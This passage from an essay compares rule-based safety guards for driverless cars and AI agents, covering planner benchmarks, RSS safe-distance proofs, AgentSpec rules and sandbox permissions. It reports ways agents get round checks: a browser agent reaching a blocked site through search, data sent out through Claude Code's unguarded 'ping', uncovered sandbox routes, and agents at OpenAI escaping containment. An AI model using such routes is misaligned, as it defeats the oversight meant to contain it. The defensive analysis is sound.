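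- A dynamic-window planner considers the speeds and turns that the car can reach in the next half-second and discards any from which it could no longer stop before an obstacle.

Four of each make sixteen combinations. People wrote the methods, but a random search set their weights and safety margins using 120 training scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Look did no tuning on the simulator used for the main test.

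That simulator, HUGSIM, reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and inserts extra cars into most of them. Its 436 scenarios range from roads with no inserted cars to roads where inserted cars steer straight at the vehicle being tested. A run ends at the first collision. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision and driving comfortably.

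UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower, with a range from 26.2 to 41.8. Their average was about 33.5, so the typical textbook planner was only slightly better than the learned one. The best combined hybrid A* with trajectory optimisation. RRT* with the same optimisation scored 41.0, which suggests that the winner was not a fluke. The best planner's advantage depended heavily on what the inserted car did:

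| What the inserted car does | Gain (± one standard error) | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Comes towards the vehicle | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crosses its path | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Drives the same way | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several of these | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| No inserted car | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
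| Steers at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, against 13 for the best textbook planner. The textbook planner's path search usually treats a standing car as an obstacle and plans a path around it. For a moving car, the textbook planner compares its own planned position at each moment with UniAD's forecast of the other car's position. This works for most oncoming traffic but fails when a car swerves towards the vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts don't include the swerve.

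Because the planners shared the same perception, Look could also identify the cause of some crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same information, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment doesn't show whether perception or planning was to blame.

Extra caution does not explain the gain. The textbook planner started more slowly, but its advantage was largest (14.6 points) in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower.

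UniAD is a weak baseline for this comparison, though. It crashed in about two-thirds of the scenarios, and newer learned models do better. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, ahead of every textbook planner, although another recent learned model, DrivoR, scored only 35.3. Published scores from other versions of the simulator reach 48.7 for DriveZero-Scale and 54.7 for TerraTransfer++. Look treats these two scores as only a rough guide, because UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions.

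Nor would anybody have known in advance which of the sixteen to choose. A lattice planner that simply followed the road was the strongest of them overall on nuScenes and on nuPlan, a simulator that supplies true object positions and a map. On HUGSIM, that planner beat UniAD's by 2.8 points, less than a third of the winner's gain.

HUGSIM also ignores the direction of traffic, so it does not penalise a planner for using the oncoming lane. That removes the trade-off in Elluswamy's puddle example. nuPlan does penalise this, and its planners that searched for their own paths cut corners through the oncoming lane and mostly scored below those that kept to the mapped route.

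The study is good evidence that hand-written planners are not obsolete. Geometry and a collision test may do better than a learned planner of UniAD's generation at getting around a stationary car or making room for an oncoming one. The study gives much weaker evidence about rare situations, because HUGSIM inserts only cars. Its scenarios contain no animals deciding whether to cross the road, one of the situations Elluswamy says are very hard to handle in explicit code.

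### Routine and interactive traffic

A second simulation study, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), separates ordinary traffic from traffic in which drivers have to negotiate. It uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from a Waymo dataset, one picked at random and the other chosen for dense traffic, crossing paths, close encounters and turns.

The rule-based planner, PDM, generates 15 plans that follow the lane at different target speeds. It assumes every other vehicle will keep its current velocity for four seconds, scores each plan for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and carries out the best one. It can't change lanes. The learned planner, called PPO after its training method, learned by trial and error in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself.

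When the surrounding traffic followed a simple car-following model, PDM scored 63.7 on the random scenes and PPO scored 58.8. On the interactive scenes, PPO scored 46.7 and PDM scored 24.0. The researchers repeated the test with seven other kinds of traffic, including aggressive and cautious drivers, and the rankings were the same each time.

Part of PDM's deficit comes from waiting. The score for a scene drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so a planner that waits behind a blocked lane gets the same score as one that crashes. This scoring makes sense for a planner, which has to get the passenger somewhere, but not for a guard.

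The learned planner rarely collided with copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in traffic that followed the car-following model, and the gap did not shrink steadily over 100 billion steps of training. A policy trained with only one style of driving can fail in unfamiliar situations, just as rules written in advance can.

Combining the two gave the best result in 15 of the 16 pairings of scene set and traffic type. The hybrid uses the rule-based planner, PDM, by default. If all 15 of PDM's plans score zero, the hybrid takes the actions that the PPO network ranks highest, simulates each for one second and scores the results with an explicit formula. In Look's figures for nuPlan's hardest test set, the top score (82.0) also goes to a learned planner with rules that refine its output, and the road-following lattice planner comes second (79.3).

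Look wrote the textbook-planner study alone and co-wrote this one, so the two are not fully independent. In Distelzweig and colleagues' test, the planners also received the true positions of other vehicles and met no traffic lights or stop signs. Still, their result helps explain why people disagree about whether rules have lost, since rules will do well when a developer tests mostly routine driving and poorly when the tests focus on crowded junctions.

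### Which companies keep a separate check

Waymo provides the best support for the claim that driverless cars carry a check on the network. Its post describes an independent onboard validation layer that compares every path the driving system proposes with hard physical limits and traffic law. The layer serves as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Thirumalai calls this design non-negotiable for expanding a driverless service safely.

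Waymo's layer combines explicit limits with learned components that help to apply them. The post describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, but doesn't say how the work is divided. One plausible reason for the mixture is that checking a speed limit only means comparing two numbers, whereas judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do.

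Waymo's example therefore supports a separate check with explicit limits more strongly than it supports a check made only of written rules. If a trained model judges the collision risk, Waymo has to measure that model's error rate, as with the learned classifiers in AWS's policies.

Thirumalai also told Axios that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at its operating scale. That would be strong evidence if Waymo published the comparison. Waymo also has an interest in the conclusion because, as Axios points out, the safety standards it wants the industry and regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest testing record. Axios adds that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route.

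Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, divides the work differently. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on a September industry conference, Nvidia's Matt Cragun described a car with two complete driving systems: a conventional "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" that works through a scene step by step and can explain its decisions in words. The reasoning stack's latest model has 34 billion parameters, and Nvidia compresses it to about two billion for use in a car. Each system proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one.

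The arrangement keeps a conventional planner in the car permanently, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such planners have been displaced. But this is a supplier's description of its own design, and the report has no figures for how often the arbitration layer chooses the classical path or whether its choices are right. At the same conference, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that hybrids had become the mainstream approach, with rules handling safety constraints and a network judging the situation. This is his own assessment, and the report cites no survey to support it.

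Tesla may be the exception, because Elluswamy's 2025 talk describes a network that produces the car's actions but no separate component that can overrule it. The safeguards he describes operate mostly before release. Engineers test new versions in a neural-network simulator, where they replay old failures and insert dangerous events, such as a car cutting across the vehicle's path. They can also inspect the driving network's extra outputs to see whether it understood a scene.

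A car may have an explicit check even if a talk about it doesn't mention one. But the premise that serious driverless systems keep such a check needs evidence about each system, and the public evidence is firm only for Waymo. The premise becomes stronger if Tesla has a check that it hasn't mentioned. If Tesla runs without one and its cars turn out to be as safe as Waymo's, the argument for rules loses its factual basis.

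### A guard that relies on the network's perception

Commercial disclosures don't show how much a check contributes, but the five-rule guard around TransFuser v6 has been evaluated in a paired test. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues summarise the result as a 15% rise in success and a fall of up to 53% in safety-critical collisions. The 15% is a relative increase, equal to 10.6 percentage points on the unfamiliar routes, and the 53% is the fall in collisions with pedestrians. Collisions with fixed parts of the road layout also roughly halved, from 15.0% of routes to 7.7%, but collisions with vehicles fell by a smaller proportion, from 4.7% to 3.3%.

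The benchmark's main score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0. The benchmark penalizes stalled routes much as it does collisions, and the guard reduced collisions but caused more stalls, with timeouts rising by five to eight percentage points. The researchers argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different in kind. That is reasonable, since arriving late is better than hitting a pedestrian, but such scoring would also favor a guard that mostly slows the car down.

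False stops do more harm where the hazards are familiar to the network. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark made up of familiar scenarios, the guard cut the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The network already completed nearly every route there without the guard, which therefore had few failures to prevent and many successful runs it could disrupt.

The guard has no perception of its own. It relies on radar returns and on the network's detected objects, overhead map of the scene and planned path. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule has nothing to act on. Three features reduce this dependence on the network. The guard uses radar to find unclassified objects, and it has logic to keep track of a confirmed obstacle that briefly disappears from the detections. The red-light rule also brakes less firmly when the network is less sure that the light is red. The researchers say the guard's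 corrections are safe only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly.

A planner and a guard that share perception can fail together. Suppose the planner fails to yield to 2% of pedestrians, and the guard misses 2% of dangerous commands. If the failures are independent, both occur for 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of pedestrians. If they all come from the same missed detections, the guard catches nothing and the rate stays at 2%. TransFuser's guard evidently lies between these extremes, since pedestrian collisions fell by about half. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but how much that helps depends partly on whether the layer has its own perception or reuses the planner's.

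Look's planners had the same limitation in a different role. They improved a great deal when UniAD's forecasts were roughly right, but not at all when a car swerved unexpectedly. Neither experiment compares rules with learning as such, because the explicit part of each system, even in the "rule-based" car, relied on a trained network's description of the road.

### Why the road record does not settle the dispute

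By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company says its safety data show that they make roads safer in the cities it serves. Tesla began later, opening its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff who could intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Elluswamy said that by early 2026 members of the public in Austin were riding without a monitor in the car. When Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua criticised end-to-end driving in 2023, they cited a live demonstration in which Tesla's system ran for about an hour between failures. Their doubts about that version are weak evidence about the current one.

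Elluswamy also says that Tesla owners travel at least twice as far between collisions when they use the company's self-driving software as when they drive manually, both on and off highways. He is comparing a network supervised by a human with a human alone, so some of the benefit may come from the supervisor. Owners may also choose to switch the system on in easier conditions. The comparison doesn't measure how safe the network would be unsupervised, as it would be in a driverless car.

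Even perfect crash records would not isolate the effect of the rules. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Waymo's hardware cost per vehicle at about ten times Tesla's. Waymo also opens each service in a limited area and expands it as results come in. If Waymo's cars crashed less often than Tesla's on comparable streets, its validation layer might be the reason, but so might the lidar or the maps. No company has published a fair test, which would run the same cars, with the same sensors and planner, over the same routes with the validation layer on and off.

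Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "end-to-end" an overloaded term in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It once meant a direct mapping from camera to steering, but it now also covers systems with maps, object lists and even safety filters, provided that training organises them around the final plan. A company can therefore move to end-to-end driving and keep a safety filter, so the number of companies using the term doesn't show how many have given up rules.

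Experiments can hold the sensors fixed, but all the paired tests described here took place in simulation. Both rivals warn about the simplest kind of test, which compares a planner's output with recordings of human driving. Elluswamy says a network can look excellent on recordings and still drive badly. Waymo objects that recorded traffic doesn't react to what the car does. Reactive simulators are better, but they contain only the hazards and driving styles that somebody built into them.

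The choice of measure can reverse a result. Look compared the road-following lattice planner with UniAD's own planner on the nuScenes recordings. The lattice planner collided less often under a strict collision test (0.14% against 0.53%) but more often under UniAD's coarser test (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarser test misplaced the box representing it.

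## What a rule can refer to in a car and in a computer

A guard can stop a dangerous action only if somebody has described that kind of action in terms the guard can test. How hard it is to write such a rule depends more on what the agent can do, and on whether the guard can recognise a harmful action from the information it receives, than on how varied the agent's requests are. The argument against rules depends on the assumption that rules are harder to write for agents than for cars because agents receive more varied requests, but varied requests do not always lead to varied actions. For example, customers can complain to an airline in countless ways, and its agent may still have only one function that cancels a booking.

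### A safe distance behind any vehicle

A driving network controls only steering and throttle or brake, so a guard against rear-end collisions only has to work out when to limit the throttle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) gave a formula for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their mathematical model of careful driving.

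"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because test driving could never supply enough evidence. It puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by experience would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The paper also accepts that no car can rule out every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash. RSS turns the legal duty to use reasonable care into definitions that a computer can check.

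The definition for a car following another in the same lane is the simplest. The smallest safe gap is

d = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead) ]₊

where

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most that the rear car will accelerate during the response time;
- b_own is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards;
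- b_lead is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car;
- [x]₊ means x, or zero if x is negative.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it is expected to while the rear car is still speeding up. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before braking at 4, and the front car brakes at 8. During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

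Comparing stopping distances is enough because the model assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car. The gap is then narrowest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. The earlier rule about the stationary van is a special case of the formula. With v_f = 0, no acceleration, a speed of 15 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the formula gives the same 30 metres. The formula applies whatever the vehicle ahead is and whatever makes it brake, so one rule covers situations that nobody has listed.

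The proof needs a second definition, the proper response. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may keep accelerating within its limit for the response time. It must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then argue by induction, starting from a safe gap. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, it has only just crossed the threshold, so by the calculation above the car can stop in time. The episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument covers the next episode.

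*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same-lane case separately in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion. It also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well a simulated car's behaviour agrees with that model.

Both proofs apply only when the car's assumptions hold. In the example, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap is 5 metres too short in the worst case. An engineer could protect against this by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but then the gap grows to 65.4 metres and the car can't drive in normal traffic. The formula comes from mechanics, but people have to decide how much caution is reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set the assumed values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

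RSS also avoids conflicts between rules. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the lowest. This works only because the designers chose their definitions carefully. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that rule could have conflicted with the duty to brake for the car in front.

The proof does not automatically apply when engineers adapt the formula. The central rule in the driving guard built by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses a similar distance but leaves out any acceleration during the response time. With the numbers above, it gives 35 metres instead of 40.4. That may be reasonable for a guard that already limits the throttle, but the shorter distance would need its own proof.

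### One rule language for three kinds of machine

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison between cars and computers, because its designers used it for a car, a household robot and an agent that writes and runs code. A rule opens with the word `rule` and a name, and closes with `end`. Between them are three clauses:

- `trigger` names an event, such as an action that is about to run, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task.
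- `check` lists predicates. The rule applies only if all of them are true, and an exclamation mark in front of a predicate reverses it.
- `enforce` lists one or more responses. The agent can stop, ask a person, carry out a prepared action, or send the problem back to the language model for a new proposal.

A complete rule for the robot is short:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
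enforce stop
end
```

If the robot has filled a mug and is about to pour it over a laptop, the rule stops it. A houseplant is on the list of things that may get wet, so the robot can water it. One rule from each domain shows how the same grammar carries over:

| Machine | Trigger | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | Python code is about to run | The code fetches an untrusted web page and outputs the content | Ask a person |
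| Household robot | The robot is about to pour | The target is not on the list of things that may get wet | Stop |
| Car | The car's situation changes | The vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres | Set new distances for following, yielding, overtaking and stopping |

Most of the difficulty is in the predicates, which somebody has to program for each domain. A shared grammar can't make a rule as general as a good physical quantity can. The car rule's predicate, for example, is crude compared with RSS because it uses a fixed distance of 10 metres. With the acceleration and braking values from the earlier example, that is enough to stop behind a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h). The car does not rely on this rule alone, since its ordinary planner still brakes for traffic and the rule only changes the planner's settings.

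For the code agent, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules, one for each kind of risk in the RedCode-Exec benchmark, which has 30 test cases per kind. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. This seems to be the basis for the claim that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs.

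The rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts in a category of code that leaks information through side effects such as timing. They also flagged 58 programs that the researchers inspected, found harmless and let run, including all 24 flagged for unsafe handling of stored data. A rule that stopped the agent instead of referring the program to a person would have blocked these harmless programs.

The robot rules did better. Without them, the simulated robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with them it completed none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. The robot is more like a car than a code agent in that it has a fixed list of actions, such as picking up, opening, pouring and throwing, and each means much the same in every kitchen.

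In driving, six rules made the car obey the law in every run, but the test had only eight scenarios. These came from a dataset of scenarios in which the car had previously broken the law, and the rules came from earlier work on repairing those same failures. Even with a random sample, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level. The result shows that the language can express useful driving rules, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on other roads.

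Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write the rules. For code, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases that o1 had not seen as examples. Many misses came from rules that were too narrow, such as a rule against deleting important configuration files that protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot, the paper gives a precision (the share of stopped actions that were dangerous) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of dangerous actions that were stopped) of 70.96%. These figures need some caution because the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would make it the recall.

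Some of the model's rules were too broad instead. One banned all pouring, which would prevent watering the houseplants. The model's rules failed in three driving scenarios. In two, they gave the wrong response to traffic lights, and in the third, they applied a bad-weather speed limit only to the fast lane. The model also wrote a collision rule that made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted its distances smoothly.

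*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), places AgentSpec among studies with a moderate risk of bias. These studies get that rating because their methods are clear, but they use curated benchmarks and limited domains, and nobody has independently repeated them. The hand-written rules for code also came from detailed descriptions of the risks in the benchmark.

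### Exact records and estimated distances

For some tasks, an agent's rule writer has a considerable advantage over a car's. The RSS formula treats the speed of the vehicle ahead as known, but a real car has to estimate it. If the sensors put the front car's speed at 20 metres per second when it is really 19, the formula gives a following distance of 40.4 metres instead of the 42.8 needed, so the car is too close even though the proof is still correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors in a separate part of their model, and want at least two independent sensor systems to be able to detect any object.

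The guard can read the exact amount of a $500 refund in the call. In the program built by Sankar and colleagues, the guard takes a snapshot of the live database before each decision and works out the facts it needs from that. If the agent reads a message claiming that the customer has already approved a change, the message doesn't affect the guard, which accepts approval only from a trusted screen. Each approval applies to one exact proposal and one state of the records, and the agent can use it only once.

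This lets a fairly small set of rules cover many tools. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code for 43 tools across retail, airline and telecom tasks. They wrote rules only for the part of each company's written policy that a guard can enforce when the agent calls a tool. The guard also depends on the records being correct.

Under these conditions, a booking agent's guard checks a short list of functions against exact records, and unusual wording in the conversation cannot change what `cancel_reservation(K7)` does. The claim that agents have a longer tail of unusual cases than cars is therefore misleading, even though the agent may receive requests stranger than anything a car encounters.

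### From a booking function to a command shell

The advantage shrinks as the tools become more general. An email function still has a definite name and recipient, but its main argument is free text. AgentSpec has a predicate for sensitive information in messages, and a simple version could look for a 16-digit card number. That version would miss the same number written out in words or split between two messages. The guard receives the exact text but still has to interpret it, much as a car has to interpret a camera image.

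The actions of an agent that works through a web browser are harder to restrict than a car's two control values, even though they are few and simple, mostly clicking, typing and scrolling. A click is a pair of screen coordinates, and clicking the same point may open an email on one page and delete it on another, whereas braking slows a car on every road. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, call this a semantic gap, meaning that people state a policy at one level of description while the software has to enforce it at another.

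In one case, blocking direct navigation to a particular website didn't keep a browser agent away from it. The agent searched for the site and clicked on the result. Many sequences of clicks lead to the same page, so it isn't practical to list and block them all.

Their solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to websites. Adding a security key to a GitLab account sends the same kind of request to the same address, however the agent finds the button. A rule can therefore refer to the request and ignore the clicks that led to it. For a policy such as "spend no more than $50 on Amazon", the guard also needs information on which request places an order and which field contains the total. Meng and colleagues want website owners to publish this information in a file called an agent sitemap. In tests, their rules blocked the prompt-injection attacks in a benchmark and added 7% to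 15% to the time taken. The approach gives the browser agent something like a booking function, but somebody has to write and maintain a sitemap for each site that needs one.

A command shell, in which an agent types instructions to the operating system, is even more open. One command can start any program, and many programs can produce the same effect. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a coding agent from reading part of a research program. Each permission rule named one command and one target. Over several revisions, the list of command names grew from 10 to 128, then 141, then 145. The shrinking additions suggest that the list was approaching completion for that one purpose. Even so, the rule writers had to name 145 commands to express the single idea that the agent must not see certain code.

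Developers of coding tools try to make such rules less dependent on exact wording. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, the coding agent OpenCode breaks each command into its grammatical parts before checking it. It identifies the files that file-handling commands refer to and asks the user before touching anything outside the project. If the user chooses to always allow a command, a dictionary of about 130 entries determines how broadly that permission applies. Approving one `git commit`, for example, can allow other commits without allowing every `git` command. This is better than matching raw text, but it shows only which program will run and with what arguments, not what the program will do.

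People also misjudge familiar commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, discusses an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. An attacker could send out private data through the address lookup that `ping` performs. The rule writer had classified `ping` by its normal purpose and had not accounted for this side effect.

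The guard from Sankar and colleagues blocks calls to tools that it can't describe. These calls, which included general shell commands, made up 13% of the calls it blocked on one security benchmark.

### The limit on checking code before it runs

If a rule refuses a program written by an agent only when the program would do harm, no analysis can apply that rule correctly to every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

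The proof for a case like "this program deletes the customer records" is short. Suppose a perfect checker D exists. Take any program Q and any input x, and build a new program R that does two things in order:

1. Run Q on x inside a sealed simulation that has no access to the records.
2. Delete the records.

R reaches the deletion only if Q finishes on x. So if D could decide whether R deletes the records, it could also decide whether Q finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so D can't exist.

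Because a real checker has to finish in reasonable time, it will refuse some harmless programs, let some harmful ones through, or both. It may also return "unknown", but then somebody has to choose between refusing the program and running it. In the terms used for guards earlier, a check on arbitrary code can't be both sound and transparent.

Both kinds of error appear in Wang and colleagues' results for code, where the rules missed most of the timing leaks and flagged 58 harmless programs. Those mistakes come from using simple predicates, and Rice's theorem doesn't explain them. The researchers suggest that tracing how data moves through a program would make one of their checks more accurate, and it probably would. The theorem implies only that such improvements will never produce a check that is right about every program.

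The theorem also rules out less than people sometimes assume. A checker can be right about every program in a restricted language, such as one without loops. It can also decide whether a program deletes anything in its first million steps by running it that far on a copy of the data. The theorem doesn't apply to the call `cancel_reservation(K7)`, because the guard doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. The same is true of a driving guard, which checks two numbers and a distance without analysing the network that produced them.

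A guard can also watch the program as it runs and block individual steps. It then only needs to recognise a deletion when the program attempts it, rather than predict whether one will happen.

### Rules about files, processes and addresses

The natural response to open-ended commands is to write rules at that lower level. Whatever language an agent uses, a program normally has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another process or connect to a network address. There are few kinds of request, and the operating system can check each one. *Permission Denied* (2026) uses restrictions of this sort to test coding agents. It sends network traffic through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, makes files read-only outside a small workspace, and runs the agent as an ordinary user without administrator rights. These limits apply to every process, whichever command the agent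 chose.

This restores much of what makes driving rules effective. One restriction on a file can replace a long list of commands that might read it, as one following distance replaces a long list of vehicles. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends such limits because it treats the model as untrusted, as AWS's scientists do. It calls for every relevant request to pass through a component that the model can't alter or avoid.

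In practice the coverage can be incomplete. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* counts 15 routes to the protected code. The operating-system restrictions, or sandbox, covered nine of them, and the command rules covered three, including two that the sandbox also covered. That left five routes uncovered. One difficulty was that the compiler had to read the protected file to build the program. The sandbox could allow this only by exempting the build's commands by name, so the rule writers had to list commands again. In 2026, agents at OpenAI also reached outside systems despite the restrictions meant to contain them.

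Even with complete coverage, rules at the operating-system level couldn't express some important distinctions. Suppose the airline keeps each booking in a separate file, and the agent needs access to all of them because any customer might call. Ana asks about her flight, and the agent opens Ben's booking by mistake. The operating system receives a request from an authorised program to read a file in an authorised folder. The request doesn't identify Ana as the customer, so a rule at this level can't express "the wrong customer's file". It also can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 refund if both are changes to the same database.

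Driving has less of this conflict. A car's controls directly affect distance and speed, which are low-level quantities but also determine whether people get hurt. A rule about them can therefore be simple, hard to avoid and close to what people care about. Many of the harms an agent can cause depend on who owns something, what somebody agreed to or why they wanted it. A file request carries little of that information, while a booking function can be designed to carry much more.

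An airline can recover some of the meaning by setting permissions separately for each conversation. When Ana logs in, its software could start an agent that has access only to her files. The operating system can then prevent the mistake, because the login system has already translated "the wrong customer" into a list of files. The security researchers' paper explains why this is hard in general. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, but the permissions an agent needs depend on a request in ordinary language and may change during the task. If Ana asks to sit next to a colleague on the same flight, the agent may need to look at one other booking. The airline then needs a rule about which details one passenger may learn about another, and a list of files can't express that rule.

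## Rare cases and badly fitting rules

Ana's wish to sit next to a colleague is an ordinary request, but an airline writing rules about refunds and cancellations could easily forget it. Forgetting one kind of request does little harm. The long tail matters because it contains so many kinds. If a thousand kinds each make up one in 20,000 requests, together they make up 5% of the total.

When an unforeseen request arrives, a guard can fail either by letting a harmful action through or by refusing a harmless one.

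### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

No log can list the situations that are missing from it, but it can indicate how common they are. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. Sort *n* observations into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind is

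P(new) ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one observation from the log. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if it was the only example, so repeating this for each of the *n* observations finds a missing kind exactly N₁ times.

Suppose an airline logs 1,000 requests. Ten common kinds account for 880 of them, another 30 kinds occur two to four times each and account for 80, and 40 kinds occur once. The estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%, so even if the airline wrote a perfect rule for each of the 80 kinds in its log, about one new request in 25 would be of a kind it had never seen. When the tail is long, the estimate falls slowly as the log grows. If the airline logged 10,000 requests and found 200 kinds that occurred once, the estimate would be 2%, so ten times as much data would only halve it.

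The estimate depends on how the airline sorts its requests, since finer categories produce more kinds that occur only once. For a guard, it makes sense to sort requests by the facts its rules test. *NOMOS*, which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, gives a banking example in which nine goals that an attacker might plant reduced to three questions, such as whether the user had named the recipient of a payment. A guard can therefore face far fewer rare kinds of case than there are rare kinds of situation in which it works.

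The method also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, so it cannot predict a strike or a power cut. It does not measure harm either, and a new kind of request may be trivial or may cost the airline more than any other.

### Missed dangers and false stops

A missed danger is a harmful action that the guard allows. It is the opposite error to a false stop, and the two accumulate differently over a task. If a guard wrongly refuses a share *f* of acceptable actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in *n* steps is

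1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a guard wrongly stops 1% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, about 39% of fifty-step tasks will have at least one false stop (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Bringing that below 5% requires a false-stop rate of about 0.1% a step. If the mistakes cluster, they affect fewer tasks but block more steps in each. For example, a rule that blocks every step of one task in a hundred also has a 1% rate, but it prevents that task from proceeding at all.

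Missed dangers are usually rarer than wrong refusals because the agent has to propose something harmful first. Suppose it does so at one step in 500, and the guard catches 95% of these proposals but wrongly refuses 1% of acceptable ones. In 100,000 steps, the guard stops 190 harmful proposals, misses ten, and wrongly refuses 998 acceptable ones. It judges 99% of all actions correctly, but only about one in six of its refusals is correct. A user would mostly experience the guard as a nuisance, and might switch it off.

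In cars, "when in doubt, stop" is not always a safe rule, because a false stop can itself cause a crash. The former safety adviser's article in IEEE Spectrum describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind. By May 2022 the US highway safety agency had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both cars. The article attributes such failures to statistical guessing, so explicit checks are not the only source of false stops.

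### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

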